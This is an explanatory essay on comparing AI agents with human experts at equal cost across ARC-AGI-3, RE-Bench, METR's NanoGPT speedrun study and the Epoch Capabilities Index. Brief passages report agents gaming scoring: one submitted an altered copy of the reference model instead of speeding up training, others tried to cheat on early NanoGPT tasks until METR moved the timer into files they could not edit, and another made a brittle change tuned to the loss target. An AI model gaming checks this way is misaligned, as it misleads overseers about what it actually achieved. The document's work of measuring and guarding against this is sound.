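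In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the model achieved this score with the adapted harness and scored 70.3% with the standard one, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. The gap is larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with the adapted harness and 49.8% with the standard one.

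ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% without a cost. TecStudio gives $4 per task, but that figure is for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a different set of tests. The best proxy is its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, whose runs with the adapted harness cost between $17,332 and $23,457. Paying people for 55 successful attempts would cost at most $978. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra cost a tenth as much as the cheapest of those runs, it would still be more expensive than people, so its 100% very probably fails a cost condition like the survey's.

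## RE-Bench: agents and human experts with both costs measured

The o3 estimates depended on guesses about mathematicians' pay or the price of the model's tokens. RE-Bench involves far less guesswork, because METR, which built it, timed the people it paid and knew what its agents cost to run. We can therefore use it to see how much uncertainty remains once the costs are known.

RE-Bench has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering. According to Binksmith and colleagues, two require faster code, three a lower loss (a measure of a model's errors) and two a higher win rate. To make the results comparable, METR scores the starting code 0 and an expert's reference solution 1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that in one task, the starting script takes 300 seconds to fine-tune a model and the reference solution takes 94. Scores can exceed 1. Epoch AI averaged the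 survey's estimates of the highest achievable score on each task and got 1.82.

The human baseline comes from 71 eight-hour runs by 61 people with professional machine-learning experience, who could use language models as assistants. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) puts their average score at 0.64.

### What each side spent

Binksmith and colleagues list the scores and costs below. The costs include renting GPUs, the chips that run the experiments. The last column is a separate estimate of what human experts would cost at each agent's score, based on log-linear interpolation between the two-hour and eight-hour results. The median expert scored 0.05 after two hours, which cost about $375 if two hours cost a quarter as much as eight.

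| | Score | Work per task | Cost | Human cost of the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 0.61 | 128 attempts of 30 minutes | $1,300 | $1,340 |
| o1-preview | 0.60 | 16 attempts of 2 hours | $600 | $1,310 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 0.39 | 128 attempts of 30 minutes | $1,500 | $810 |
| Median expert | 0.66 | 8 hours | $1,500 | |
| Best of eight experts | 1.27 | 8 runs of 8 hours | $10,000 | |

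The organisers accepted the new Claude's score of 0.61 because it cost less than people would for the same score, but on this calculation the difference was only 3%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored almost as well for less than half the money. The old Claude's score of 0.39 would have failed the cost condition, because it cost nearly twice as much as people would for that score.

GPU rental matters much more to the agents' cost than to the human experts'. METR's Neev Parikh said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, that one task needs no GPUs, others need one or two, and the most demanding needs at least six. The o1-preview runs cost $600 for 32 hours, or about $19 an hour, so the GPUs can't have cost more than that on average. At that rate, a person working for eight hours would use at most $150 of GPU time, a tenth of the $1,500. For the agents, rental could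 have been most of the bill. The new Claude took 64 hours to reach a score that a person reaches in about seven, so it needed roughly nine times as much GPU time. Counting only tokens would make the agents look much cheaper than they were.

The rest of the person's cost is at least $169 an hour, more than three times the $50 that the organisers assumed for graduate students on FrontierMath.

METR compared agents and human experts over equal time rather than at equal cost. Parikh said that this was simpler, although METR would have liked to vary the spending on labour and on computation separately. The choice greatly affects how the agents rank, because an hour of agent work cost about a tenth as much as an hour of human work. Over eight hours, the leading agents ranked between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts, but at about the same cost, the new Claude nearly matched the median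 expert.

### Why the best of many attempts counts

The organisers counted the best of several attempts on RE-Bench because agents, like people, can usually see their scores and pick their best result. Only the Scaling Law Experiment task hides the score. METR left this task out when it tested DeepSeek's models because models often did well on it by luck, and keeping the best of many runs would have given them an unfair advantage.

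Keeping the best result also means keeping any undetected cheating. Parikh described an agent that was supposed to make training faster but instead skipped the training and submitted a slightly altered copy of the reference model. If one attempt in 128 does this and nobody notices, that attempt sets the agent's score. METR therefore checked some of the DeepSeek runs by hand and found no cheating.

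The human score of 1.27 is also the best of eight runs, but few employers would pay eight engineers to do the same task and use only the best result. An expert at the 90th percentile scored 1.22 in a single eight-hour run. Even if that expert cost three times as much as the median expert, the run would cost $4,500, less than half the cost of the eight runs behind the 1.27. Binksmith and colleagues acknowledge that hiring better people might be a cheaper way to reach high scores. The cost of getting a high score from human experts thus depends on whether an employer can identify the best engineers in advance.

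### The shape of the two curves

The three human results allow a small test of the straight-line assumption behind the o3 estimate. A log-linear line from 0.05 at $375 to 1.27 at $10,000 puts the cost of scoring 0.66 at about $1,940. The survey's figure is $1,500, so an estimate from the two endpoints alone would have been 29% too high, a small error compared with the doubts about o3's costs. However, the three points don't strictly belong on one curve, because the first two describe a typical expert and the third describes the best of eight.

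METR also asked people to do well at two hours and as well as possible at eight. It warns that these competing aims may have lowered their scores at both times. Someone who planned only for the eight-hour score might have spent longer on a difficult idea that produced no improvement in the first two hours.

Agents make progress much sooner than human experts. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 with 16 hours per task did about as well as an expert at the 28th percentile, and o1 reached roughly the same score with one hour. The $600 spent on o1-preview would pay for a little over three hours of an expert's time, enough for a score of about 0.26 on the straight line. The agents' lead had almost disappeared by $1,300, and beyond $1,500 the survey has results only for people.

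The agents' curve also depends on how testers divide the budget. joelbkr notes that a single attempt typically stops improving after a while, but a simple program can launch many short attempts and keep the best. After a little experimentation, METR gave the DeepSeek models half an hour per attempt. Splitting the time this way would work very badly for people. Four experts working for two hours each cost the same as one working for eight, but even a 90th-percentile expert scores only 0.20 after two hours. A fair comparison lets agents and experts each divide the budget in the way that suits them.

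How fast the best score in k attempts rises with k depends on how often an agent does unusually well. If scores on separate attempts are normally distributed, the expected best score is 0.56 standard deviations above the average for 2 attempts, 1.77 for 16 and 2.59 for 128. The first eightfold increase in attempts therefore adds 1.20 standard deviations, and the second adds only 0.83. With attempts on a logarithmic scale, a straight line from 2 to 128 would be 0.19 standard deviations too low at 16. If very good attempts are more common, as in an exponential distribution, each doubling adds nearly the same amount and the straight line is accurate.

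The early RE-Bench data looked more like the straight line. According to joelbkr, METR's staff had expected the agents' curves to flatten quickly, and the scores seemed to level off slightly between 12 and 20 attempts. With more data, the curves never quite flattened.

Even with both costs known, one result per agent isn't enough to find the cost-matched score. o1-preview had spent $600, less than half of what people would cost. If its score rose by 0.05 with each doubling of the budget, it would match the human score at about 0.67, with each spending $1,540. If it rose by 0.10, they would match at 0.79, with each spending $2,250. METR has since generalised this comparison into the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent matches or beats people given the same money.

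### The resolution at 1.13

The survey's RE-Bench question resolved at 1.13, close to the median forecast of 1.1. Epoch AI says the figure comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and covers only five of the seven tasks. Google left out two tasks that need internet access, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). One is to fine-tune GPT-2 to answer questions, and the other is to build scaffolding for programming contests in Rust.

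Google ran the model 24 times on each remaining task, for up to two hours per run. To estimate what the model could achieve in 32 hours, it repeatedly drew random samples of 16 runs and took the best score in each. For the task with the hidden score, it used the average instead. A sample can include the same run more than once, and the best of the 24 runs appears in about half the samples, so one lucky run can raise a task's score considerably.

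Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13 over five tasks, for a total of 5.65. Its average over all seven would have been 0.81 if it had scored zero on the two tasks that were not run, or 1.09 if it had matched the reference solution on both. The matching Manifold market, *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, had separate ranges for 0.8 to 1.0 and 1.0 to 1.2, so the missing tasks could have changed which traders won.

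Google DeepMind later gave Gemini 3 Pro's average as 1.04. The organisers may have worked out 1.13 from the chart of individual tasks in Google's first report, since they had previously read o4-mini's score off a graph. If the answer had been 1.04, the median forecast would have been slightly too high instead of slightly too low.

Google reports the runs' hours but not their dollar cost, so the cost condition again needs an estimate. On a straight line between the two most expensive human results, people would need about $6,500 to score 1.13. Over 32 hours, the agent could therefore cost up to about $200 an hour and still meet the condition, which is more than ten times what o1-preview cost. A 90th-percentile expert paid at the median expert's rate could reach that score for about $1,330, which would still allow the agent $41 an hour. Even this rough estimate is enough to show that Gemini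 3 Pro's score very probably met the condition.

By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 1.27 on RE-Bench in Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation, matching the best of eight human experts. However, the human score covers all seven tasks, and Google had left two of them out of its earlier test.

### Two models without a score

Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 might have scored above 1.13 if someone had tested them. The best available evidence is Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a dataset built from METR's published logs that marks each run as a success or a failure. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 62% of its runs, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each succeeded in 35%. This suggests that Opus 4.5 would have beaten Gemini 3 Pro and that GPT-5.2 would have come close to it.

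But for older models in the same dataset, success rates predict the survey's scores poorly. The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 9% of runs and o1-preview in 1%, yet their survey scores were almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.60. The old Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 8% of runs but scored 0.39. Differences in scaffolding and attempt length probably explain some of the mismatch.

The mismatch also arises because an agent that succeeds 35% of the time and one that succeeds 62% of the time are both almost certain to succeed at least once in 16 independent attempts. The survey's score then depends on how far the best attempt exceeds the pass mark, which a success rate doesn't measure. Opus 4.5 would probably have scored above 1.13, but these figures don't show by how much.

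A higher score would also have made some forecasters look more accurate. AI Futures Project reports that two of its staff, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, did worst on the RE-Bench question because they expected faster progress. Part of their error may have arisen because nobody measured the strongest model.

### Would a human-sized budget raise most scores?

Joel Becker of METR thinks that RE-Bench is typical and that many benchmarks understate what agents can do because testers set the agents' budgets too low. He thinks the budget should let an agent continue until its score stops rising or, for questions about cost, until it has cost more than a person would for the same task.

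One of Becker's examples is PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. People with doctoral-level training scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. Becker accepts that the difference in time may have been reasonable in April 2025, when the best models stopped improving after a few hours. He expects models from a year later to use the extra time much better.

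Another example is PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to improve a language model. Some agents stopped after two to four hours, even though longer runs tended to score higher. This supports Becker's claim that the scores are too low, but a larger budget would not help an agent that stops early unless the scaffolding also makes it continue or start again.

Critics reply that spending more soon stops helping. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* predicts that a model's costs will at first rise in proportion to the length of the task, much as a person's do. Beyond a certain level, each further improvement will take increasing computation, while the human cost will keep rising at the same rate. In a 2025 discussion, *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a commenter similarly doubted that raising METR's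 limit of two million tokens would do much, but added that the limit might already be out of date. AISI later found that some cybersecurity tasks needed more than ten million tokens, which suggests that it was.

A more serious problem is that most paid work, unlike RE-Bench, has no score that an agent could use to pick its best attempt. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested agents on 18 real tasks from two software projects and found that they often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Keeping whichever attempt passes the most tests will not necessarily fix any of these faults.

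METR also found that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' patches that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. Maintainers reject many patches written by people too, so Becker thinks agents compare less badly with people than that figure alone implies.

Becker's argument is therefore strongest for tasks where the agent can check a reliable score as it works, and the RE-Bench results support him there. It is weaker for FrontierMath, where o3 could not check its answers against the correct ones. Extra money could buy longer reasoning or more votes, but an estimator can't work out from the RE-Bench curves how much either would have raised o3's score.

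## METR's NanoGPT study: drawing the whole curve instead of two points

In July 2026 METR published a study that tracked the performance of six agents across budgets of up to $10,000 and compared them at every level of spending with people doing the same work. The survey's organisers, by contrast, had drawn each FrontierMath curve through two guessed points, and for RE-Bench they had one measured point per agent.

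METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every run uses eight H100 GPUs, and the clock stops when the model's loss on a fixed sample of web text reaches 3.28. Contestants may change anything in the training recipe. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The contest suits a cost comparison because progress is measured by a single number, a test takes only minutes, and recent progress has come in many small steps.

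### What people pay for a 1% speedup

METR had to estimate how long the contributors had worked. It interviewed two of the most prolific, who said that six of their records took 142 hours for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion, which gave 10 hours per 1%. These estimates were too low for the six records that METR could check, so it multiplied them by 1.58 and got 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, this is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

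The human curve is therefore a straight line, s_H(x) = x/2,500, where x is the money spent and s_H is the speedup in per cent. Each further 1% speedup cost about the same as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR found this surprising, since the easy improvements should run out.

This line is the weakest part of the study. The 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which by itself gives a range of $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. One of the two contributors also reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which METR left out. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work on the six records. If other contributors do as much background thinking, the price of 1% is closer to $5,000.

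### Six agents with $10,000 each

Each agent started from record 78, with a training time of 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 on model calls and GPU time over five days. METR gave the agents continuous access to 32 GPUs, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

Training times vary even when the code is identical, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will appear to make progress through luck alone. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If all of them were equally fast and the agent had timed each one once, the best time would beat the average by about three standard deviations. METR therefore re-ran every solution an agent had reported as faster, more than 40 times each, along with the top three solutions for every $500 spent. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 kept a speedup of about 1.5% and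 GPT-5.5 about 1%.

METR also had to guard against cheating and against models recalling known improvements. Agents had tried to cheat in early versions of the task, so METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files the agents could not edit. In trial runs that started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 applied later improvements it remembered from training, so METR did not use those runs as evidence. No model showed any knowledge of the records after number 78.

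On the re-checked results, Opus 4.8 did at least as well as people for the same money up to $3,300, and GPT-5.5 did so up to $2,300. That limit was $0 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, and the lowest limit among the other models was $600. With the full $10,000, people would have gained 4% at METR's rate, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8.

Even if an agent beats people at $1,000, running it twice won't double the gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, and the first run has already made many of those. Earlier agents limit later ones in the same way. An AI set at least one record before number 78, so the test may understate how much these agents could improve code that only people had optimised.

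The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth merging. The maintainer rejected one change as too brittle because it froze part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Counting only the mergeable changes leaves speedups of 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5. People could match those for $2,250 and $1,250 respectively, so neither agent can have outperformed people at budgets above those amounts.

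### The same crossing point, measured in dollars

METR defines the expenditure horizon formally in a separate review of capability metrics. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x and s_H(x) is the human score for the same money, the horizon is

E = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

The supremum, written "sup", is in ordinary cases the largest x that meets the condition. The largest is needed because an agent's curve rises in steps, so the agent may fall behind people and then catch up again. At x = 0 neither the agent nor people have gained anything, so an agent that never makes progress has a horizon of $0.

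Using the survey's revised FrontierMath costs, o3's expenditure horizon is $920 per problem, the budget at which o3 and the mathematicians both score 24.1%. METR reports the budget at this kind of crossing point, whereas the organisers reported the score. For Opus 4.8, the equivalent of the cost-matched score is a speedup of 3,300/2,500, or 1.3%.

METR measured the agent's curve but had to estimate the human one, so it recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher price for human work. Dividing each horizon by the corresponding human price of a 1% speedup gives the percentage speedup where the curves cross.

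| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speedup there | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

If human work is four times as expensive as METR thought, the horizons grow about fourfold and the speedups barely change. The $14,400 is more than the planned budget, so METR presumably extended the curve. But if human work costs $1,000 per 1%, both the horizon and the speedup fall sharply, and GPT-5.5 overtakes Opus 4.8. The score at the crossing point is only reliable where the agent's curve is nearly flat. On the left of the curve, where the agent is still improving quickly, an error in the assumed wage can make both the horizon and the speedup badly wrong.

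Cheaper experiments would not have raised Opus 4.8's horizon much. The model found improvements totaling 1.5%, which people could match for $3,750, so its horizon could not have passed that even with free GPUs.

### Parallel curves and agents that are always ahead

Like the FrontierMath estimate, the horizon is unstable when the two curves are nearly parallel. If METR underestimated people by a small amount δ at every budget, the true crossing point is lower by about

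δ / (s_H′ − s_A′)

where s_H′ and s_A′ are the slopes of the two curves. In the NanoGPT study, the human line gains 0.04 percentage points per $100 and Opus 4.8's curve is almost flat beyond $3,300, so an error of 0.1 points moves the horizon by about $250. If the agent's slope were nine-tenths of the human one, the same error would move it by $2,500.

The horizon also fails when the agent is ahead at every budget, because the curves then never cross. Take an invented set of 100 programming problems and two agents:

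| Budget per problem | People | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10% | 40% | 45% |
| $20 | 25% | 50% | 65% |
| $40 | 45% | 55% | 80% |
| $80 | 65% | 58% | 88% |
| $160 | 80% | 60% | 92% |

With log-linear interpolation, Agent A's horizon is about $60 per problem, at a score of 57%. Agent B has no horizon in this range, so we can only say that it would be more than $160. This bound doesn't distinguish Agent B from an agent twice as good.

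Real agents may be getting close to this. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out, METR did not test models released after Opus 4.8, such as Claude Fable 5. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 18 models on a related contest about the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the model during training. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 ran for longer, but it also led after 24 hours, with 41% against 16% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. Prime Intellect gives tokens and hours but no dollar costs, so nobody can calculate a horizon from its results.

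### Cost at a fixed score

One measure that still works for Agent B is the human-relative cost, which compares what people and the agent each spend to reach a chosen score s̄:

human-relative cost = s_H⁻¹(s̄) / s_A⁻¹(s̄)

Here s⁻¹(s̄) is the lowest cost of reaching the score s̄. Agent B reaches 65% for $20 and people need $80, so the ratio of human cost to agent cost is 4. At 80%, Agent B needs $40 and people need $160, so the ratio is still 4, and a single number describes Agent B's advantage at both scores well.

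For Agent A, the ratio depends on the score. It is about 2.4 at 50%, where people need $48 and the agent $20, but falls to 1 at the crossing point and 0.4 at 60%. By the survey's revised figures, o3's ratio was 28.6 at a score of 8% and 0.83 at 25%, so someone could have made the model look good or bad by choosing the score.

Comparing models at a fixed score also works when people and AI work together. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random, to speed up a fine-tuning script. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a ratio of 1.8. These are hours of human work, so a comparison in dollars would have to add the cost of each model.

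### Cost per correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a measure that needs no curve. If one attempt at a problem costs C and succeeds with probability R, and attempts are independent, a correct answer takes 1/R attempts on average. The cost-of-pass is therefore

v = C/R

If Agent A had a 50% chance of solving each problem at $20 per attempt, its cost-of-pass would be $40. Two independent attempts would then solve 75% of the problems at $40 per problem. The table shows that Agent A solves only 55% at that budget, so it does not have a 50% chance on every problem. It can solve some and will probably never solve others, however many attempts it makes.

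Erol and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating the cost-of-pass, v, separately for each problem. It is infinite if the model never succeeds, so they include a human expert as an option and take whichever option is cheapest. Suppose that an expert charges $200 for each of the 100 problems and is always right, and that an agent either always or never solves a given problem at a given budget. Using the cheapest option for each problem, the average cost per problem is $94 with Agent A and $43 with Agent B, compared with $200 for the expert alone. The 40 problems that Agent A can't solve account for 85% of its average. The calculation assumes that the buyer knows in advance which problems to send to the expert.

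To estimate what an expert costs, Erol and colleagues first look for the pay and working time of the people who created the benchmark. If these are not recorded, they use closely related studies, or estimate the time from context, such as contest rules, and take the hourly rate from a comparable market, such as specialised tutoring. Their results for the 30 problems of AIME 2024 fit an expert price of about $20 per problem. For instance, the average cost per problem with Llama-3.1-8B available is $15.33, which matches 23 problems at $20 and seven at almost nothing.

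They also assume that a qualified expert is nearly always right, so the expert's cost-of-pass equals their fee. That assumption is reasonable for a school competition but not for FrontierMath. In Epoch AI's contest, the human cost-of-pass was about $260, five times the cost of an attempt.

Someone also has to find out whether the answer is right. METR's review notes that GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work from real jobs, has cost measures that include expert review and human rework as well as the model's own cost. In a simple version, the expected cost of a finished task is

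model's cost + review + (1 − R) × expert's cost

For Agent A at $20 per problem, the total is $120 if checking is free and $170 if the expert charges $50 to check each answer, so the saving falls from $80 per problem to $30. In the NanoGPT study, METR did not include the maintainer's time in the agents' costs, although the maintainer had to separate the useful changes from the brittle ones.

### Do budgets change the answer?

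Ajeya Cotra doubts that budgets usually matter much. In a footnote to her forecasts for 2026, she writes that an AI often either can't do a task for any realistic amount of money or can do it far more cheaply than a person. If so, finding a crossing point is rarely worth the trouble. She was writing about her own predictions, though, and for unclear cases she uses a cost condition like the survey's.

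The AIME results fit her view. With o3-mini available, the average cost was $2.03 per problem. If the expert costs $20 per problem, that average implies that three problems went to the expert and the rest cost about three cents each, with hardly anything in between. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 illustrate the other half of her claim, since they made no progress on NanoGPT with $10,000. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens in every period it covers, and that offsetting a tenfold cut in training takes roughly 25 times more inference.

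Fast progress also supports Cotra's argument, because a task that is barely affordable with one model may soon be cheap with the next. In January, her median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that this already seemed too low in March, because the estimated task length had risen from about five hours to 12 between two models released two and a half months apart.

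The best evidence against her comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The budgets grew by very different amounts, so the last column below gives the average gain in points per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget to largest tested, in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
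| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues tested TerminalBench at only about a third above its usual budget, but concluded that going beyond the usual budget gains little. Per doubling of the budget, TerminalBench scores rose nearly as much as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench scores barely changed, even with 625 times as many tokens.

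The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied so much between models that the margin is plus or minus 11 points. The models could also submit many answers to a problem and get credit if any was right, which the survey would not have allowed. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra guesses.

Even if the whole gain is real, it doesn't quite contradict Cotra. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, ten million tokens cost between $100 and $500, depending on the mix of input and output. On the survey's human curve, people would need about $1,000 per problem to score 25%, and more for higher scores. The extra tokens could therefore raise the score while the model stayed cheaper than people, so a tester's token limit can affect the score a lot even where the limit set by human wages does not.

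McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models improved mainly by solving new tasks and solving them more reliably. On FrontierMath, the number of tokens needed per solved problem did not clearly fall. This too suggests that the choice of model often matters more than the budget.

Cotra's rule works less well for open-ended work and long interactive tasks. On NanoGPT, Opus 4.8 was better value than people at $3,000 and worse at $5,000, so any estimate of its performance there has to specify a budget. GPT-6 Astra could finish nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games, but at about 19 times the human cost. A benchmark average is also more sensitive to budget than a single task, because some of its problems are usually close to the limit of what the model can do. An estimator can often skip the cost calculation for one yes-or-no task with a short answer, but it is safer to do it for a percentage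 score.

### Larger bills for larger tasks

A model's inference cost can rise without becoming a larger share of the human price. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research distinguishes between spending more on the same task and taking on larger tasks. Suppose one model costs $5 to run on a job for which a person would charge $50, and its successor costs $50 to run on a job for which a person would charge $500. The bill is ten times as large, but both models cost a tenth of the human price. If the successor had cost $50 on the original job, it would have been no cheaper than a person.

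Greenblatt therefore prefers to plot performance against cost as a fraction of the human cost, and counts only movement along that axis as inference scaling. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models that could do larger tasks at the same low fraction. One exception is the AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where he thinks a much higher fraction probably helped. His charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they are not evidence for it.

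The NanoGPT agents were spending more on the same task, so their costs approached and eventually passed the human cost. On a benchmark like FrontierMath, a model that spends more may also solve problems that would have cost people more, so the model's cost and the human cost can rise together. When a new model's cost doubles, an estimator should therefore ask how much the human cost of matching its score has risen. A reader of Greenblatt's post proposed a similar test for AI progress as a whole, which is whether inference costs are doubling faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete.

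## The Epoch Capabilities Index: estimating a missing score from other benchmarks

All the estimates so far used a cost figure, whether measured, borrowed or guessed. When nobody has tested a model on a benchmark, as with o3 on Cybench in May 2025, there is no run to put a cost on. But the model usually has scores on other benchmarks, and models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, uses this tendency to put models and benchmarks on one scale, from which anyone can estimate a missing score.

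### One ability, one difficulty, one slope

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind the index. Each AI model m has a single ability, C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b. The expected score is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

This is the logistic S-curve again, with ability in place of the logarithm of cost. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to ability, but only over a narrow range. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the benchmark responds over a wider range but gives noisier results.

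A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the values that bring the curves closest to the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to fit 253 such values. The method can compare two models with no benchmark in common, because scores from other models link the benchmarks the two models took.

Only differences in ability affect the predictions, so the scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and gives a range of plausible values for each model's ability.

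### A worked prediction: o3 on ARC-AGI

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the released o3 has an ability of 147.06, with a 90% interval from 145.34 to 148.51. The exponent is 0.21 × (147.06 − 145.4) = 0.35, so

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.35)) = 59%

Putting the two ends of the ability interval into the same equation gives 50% and 66%.

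That interval is for the average score of models with o3's ability. Individual models' scores vary around that average, and Epoch gives them a standard deviation of 2σ_b × √(s(1 − s)), where s is the expected score and σ_b measures how noisy the benchmark is. If σ_b is 0.1, the central value in Epoch's starting assumptions, the standard deviation for o3 is about 10 points. Including this variation along with the uncertainty about ability widens the 90% interval to roughly 41–77%.

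The released o3's 53% at medium effort falls inside that interval. (Epoch's data probably already included an ARC-AGI result for o3, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't test the method.)

Errors in a model's estimated ability change its expected score less when the benchmark's slope is shallower. WeirdML has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a slope of 0.08. O3's expected score on WeirdML is 53%, with an interval of 50–56% before adding the scatter.

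### How close the predictions come

The usual test is to hide some known scores, predict them from the rest and compare. Ho and colleagues did this with a tenth of their data at a time. The predictions explained 86% of the variance in the hidden scores, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 10 points. Other statistics in the paper imply an error of about 7 points on the scores used to fit the model. Replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% worked equally well.

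Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the table. Their method, BenchPress, converts scores to log-odds and adds an offset for each model, an offset for each benchmark and a correction based on two further factors. When they hid half of each model's scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. The improvement on Ho and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because a median ignores the size of the worst misses. If errors follow a normal distribution, a root-mean-square error of 10 points corresponds to a median error of 6.7.

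They also tested a situation closer to an estimator's: a newly released model with few scores. For 27 models, they used only data from older models plus a handful of the new model's own results. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But they counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 scores in the table, revealing ten makes 40% of the errors zero. The median can then be 2.6 points even if only about a sixth of the predictions of unknown scores were that close.

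A language model can make the same kind of prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models, and its median error was 3.5 points when they included the real names of the models and benchmarks. Without the names, the error was 4.7 points, about the same as BenchPress's. GPT-5.5 may have reproduced some of the scores from its training data, which it could not do for a score that nobody has published.

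Another approach is to train a general model in advance to fill gaps in tables. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) applies such a model to four tables of benchmark scores, including the BenchPress data, without retraining it for each table.

The index's error on a particular benchmark can be much larger than its average error. Ho and colleagues found that it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The index gives each model a single ability score, so it can't represent this kind of specialisation.

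FrontierMath shows the problem too. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists the following results on the old version of the benchmark, with an ability for each effort setting:

| Model and effort | Ability | FrontierMath score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high | 143.5 | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 144.1 | 20% |
| o3, high | 144.3 | 10% |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 10% |
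| GPT-5, high | 149.6 | 27% |

GPT-5 mini and o3 had almost the same ability, but one scored twice as high as the other.

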